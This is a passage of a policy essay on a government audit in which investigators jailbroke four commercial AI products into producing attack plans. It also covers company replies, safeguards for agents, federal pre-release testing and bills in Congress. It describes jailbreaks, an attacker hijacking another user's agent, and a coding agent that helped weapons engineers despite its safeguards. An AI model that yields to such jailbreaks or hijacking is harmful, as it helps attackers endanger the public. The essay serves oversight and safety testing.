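Anthropic conceded the most. It accepted that a determined tester can succeed and wrote that "we take the finding seriously", Mascaro reports. Its objection to comparing the models is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the finding about any individual product.

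Anthropic has set itself a standard that outsiders could test. It says no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so it tries to make jailbreaks "either narrow" or "very expensive to produce", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). GAO's methods don't sound expensive, since the agency called them common and they took less than 12 hours per platform. However, Anthropic was describing its work on Fable 5, and GAO tested whichever version of Claude was on sale in the spring. The company may also work harder to block help with biological weapons than help with a conventional attack.

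Google and OpenAI replied that GAO had tested older versions of their products. OpenAI also acknowledged that it has more to do, and SpaceXAI described its efforts to make each new model safer, according to Mascaro. All four companies told GAO that they test their systems continually and have several layers of security, ABC News reports.

There is some support for the claim that newer products are safer. In CyberScoop's 2025 article *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University who studies AI and cybersecurity, said that in his experience commercial models were getting harder to jailbreak with each release. He was mainly comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5. This is one researcher's impression of models that are now old, but it suggests that the companies' replies have some basis.

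GAO could check the replies by running its tests again. Repeating the same prompts would be easy, but a company that had seen them could block them without fixing the underlying weakness. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, so this could happen. Asking new investigators to pursue the same goal would provide better evidence. If they typically needed 100 hours instead of fewer than 12, the safeguards would have improved a great deal, even if every investigator eventually succeeded.

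### Safeguards for agents

An agent carries out a task in many steps, and a safeguard that checks each step separately may find nothing wrong. Looking up an address, writing a short program and sending an email are all normal office work. Whether they are harmful in combination depends on the user's goal. The user may have lied about that goal or split the work among several products. If one company's agent does the research and another's writes the software, neither company has a record of the whole task.

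Raz thought coding tools were a particular weakness because they are "a lot less thoughtful about the bigger picture" than chatbots. His description fits Anthropic's coding agent, which the weapons engineers in Yemen used to build working simulation tools despite the safeguards.

A high refusal rate on openly harmful tasks suggests that an agent will stop careless users, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent will stop a careful user who never states the harmful goal. Refusals also need to come early, since an agent that completes nine steps and refuses the tenth may already have done most of the damage. A better test would measure how much of the whole task the agent completed and let the tester try again after each refusal, as GAO's investigators did.

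Agents can also do harm when the user is innocent. CyberScoop reports that US government researchers testing OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent found a way for an attacker to take over another person's agent, which worked about half the time. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought the weaknesses involved were "useless" to an attacker because of other security measures. Training the model to refuse harmful requests from its user doesn't help much in a case like this, because the user hasn't asked for anything harmful.

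An agent's task can be interrupted at more points than a conversation can. The developer can limit which websites the agent can visit, review its actions as it works, or make it ask for permission before it spends money. Asking for permission helps protect an honest user whose agent has made a mistake or come under someone else's control, but a malicious user will simply approve the next step. To stop a malicious user, someone else has to check what the agent is doing, such as the AI company, a bank or the website where the agent is trying to open an account.

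### What the government tests now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a team in the Commerce Department, tests AI models before release. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden and signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI, as Grok's developer was then called, joined the programme in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The developers of all four products in GAO's tests therefore take part, though participation is voluntary.

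Rozen and Godoy report in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that CAISI concentrates on cyberattacks against American infrastructure, chemical and biological weapons, and attempts to corrupt the data used to train models. Homemade bombs and armed attacks on substations are not on that list. Putting biology and hacking ahead of them is sensible, because the worst outcomes could be much larger and AI may provide help there that a search engine can't. But under these priorities, a model could pass every federal test and still produce the plans that GAO obtained.

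Some of the government's tests also measure something different from GAO's. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* notes that the companies agreed to provide models with few or no safeguards. Testing such a model shows how dangerous it could be if every safeguard failed, whereas GAO tested the finished products with their safeguards in place. The government needs both results because how strong a model's safeguards need to be depends on how much harm it could do. A model that could help kill thousands of people needs better safeguards than GAO encountered.

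Federal researchers have also tested safeguards. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, worked with Anthropic and found a jailbreak so serious that the company rebuilt its whole safeguard system instead of patching the flaw, CyberScoop reports. OpenAI gave the British team unreleased safeguards and versions of its models with no protections. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that deeper access helped government testers find more sophisticated weaknesses.

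Because GAO tested covertly, the companies couldn't prepare, and investigators used the same product as everyone else. Cooperative testing is better for finding and fixing flaws before release, but covert tests are a better check on whether those fixes reached the public. Covert testing is also inexpensive and is still needed alongside the cooperative programme.

The White House has added a voluntary framework that covers whether advanced models can find software flaws or support sophisticated cyberattacks, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026). The framework is relevant to Walsh's concern about agents because agents already do much of the work in hacking, but it wouldn't have covered GAO's two bomb plans.

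### What Congress is considering

GAO made no recommendations, Lichtenberg notes, which leaves the choice of remedy to Congress.

Hassan plans to hold a hearing on AI risks and ways to improve safety soon after the new Congress begins in January 2027, one of her first as chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. She could ask each company how its current product performs on a new round of GAO's tests, and how long it took to notice the investigators' account. General assurances from the companies about layered protection would add little, because GAO's report already includes them.

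Republicans are also interested in the subject. In March 2026, August Pfluger, a congressman from Texas, asked GAO to find out how AI has changed what violent extremists can do, and how federal agencies work with technology companies to limit extremists' use of it (Pfluger, 2026). His request is broader than Hassan's, which led to a demonstration that misuse is possible. It is also more useful in one respect, because an answer could show whether AI has made real extremists more capable.

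Pfluger also sponsored a bill that would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess every year how terrorist groups use generative AI. The House passed it in November 2025. By spring 2026 the Senate had not voted on it, and it was in the committee that Hassan will chair, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Pfluger Warns of AI Threat, Seeks GAO Probe*. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

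The bill's main benefit would be a yearly record, which could help show whether the risk is growing. It would not require any company to add a safeguard or accept an outside test. It also concerns terrorist groups, but several of the attackers known to have consulted a chatbot acted alone, so Congress might want to widen it.

MeriTalk also reports that Hassan and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, called for a coordinated federal response after a cyberattack that used AI against 30 organisations. The parties can agree that a threat exists and still disagree on binding rules for AI companies, which is the harder question.

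### Should safeguards be mandatory?

The best argument for a legal requirement is that the people at risk from an attack are mostly not the AI company's customers. A company loses business immediately if it refuses too many honest requests, while the harm from a dangerous answer may never happen and usually falls on strangers. Companies have other reasons to be careful, including lawsuits and the consciences of the people who run them, but competition gives each one a reason to spend less on safeguards than the public would want. A rule that applied to all of them would reduce that pressure.

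Voluntary arrangements also leave outsiders relying on the companies' word. Anthropic assured Congressman Greg Casar that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the behaviour seen in three incidents involving its models. In his reply, Casar (2026) called this "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withheld its logs. The four companies' claims to have improved since GAO's tests may well be true, but a reader can't check them either. A law could give independent testers the access they need, provided they keep dangerous details secret.

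A bad rule could still do more harm than good, as the government showed in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Amazon had raised concerns about a jailbreak that let the model Fable write short programs showing that a software flaw is real. Axios reports that Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who saw Amazon's findings, said the prompts were meant for defensive work. Security teams often use such programs to understand and fix flaws, so it isn't clear that the safeguards failed.

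The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* argues that no company can meet a rule demanding unbreakable models, and that it makes more sense to ask how severe a breach is and how quickly the company responds. That seems right, because a law requiring perfection would stop honest developers from releasing anything and give less honest ones a strong reason not to look for flaws. Rules that list particular safeguards would become outdated, because attackers' methods change faster than Congress can amend a law.

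A more practical law would require outside tests and set a minimum for how much effort a product must withstand. The testers could measure how many hours a skilled person needs to get a viable plan, and how soon the company notices. A regulator could raise the minimum as safeguards improve. Large companies could afford the tests more easily than small ones, so the law might apply only to the most capable or most popular products. Companies would also be tempted to prepare for the test rather than for attackers, which is one reason to keep some of the testing covert.

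Critics of regulation can fairly object that people can avoid all of this by running a model on their own computer. No company can suspend their account or read their conversations, and they can remove many of the developer's protections. Raz told CyberScoop that such models are the "most likely to do what you say". The US government has little legal power over foreign developers, and it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. At a House hearing in June 2026, witnesses discussed Chinese models that are capable, cheap and easy to run locally, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. One witness warned about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more advanced one. The new model can gain the advanced model's abilities without its safeguards.

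Strict rules on American downloadable models could make this worse if they pushed more people towards Chinese ones. A speaker quoted in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* wanted the United States to offer capable models that companies and governments could adapt. That would reduce dependence on China, but an American model that anyone can modify is no harder to misuse than a Chinese one.

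Regulation is unlikely to keep AI away from every attacker, because some would switch to an unrestricted model after a refusal. Others wouldn't know how, or would lose interest, so rules for the most popular products could still save lives. Many attackers use whatever tools they already have. The gunman in Florida and the bomber in Las Vegas both asked ChatGPT.

Against attackers who switch models, the government has to rely on measures that don't depend on the AI industry. Stronger physical protection at substations, for example, makes an attack harder whichever model the attackers used to plan it.
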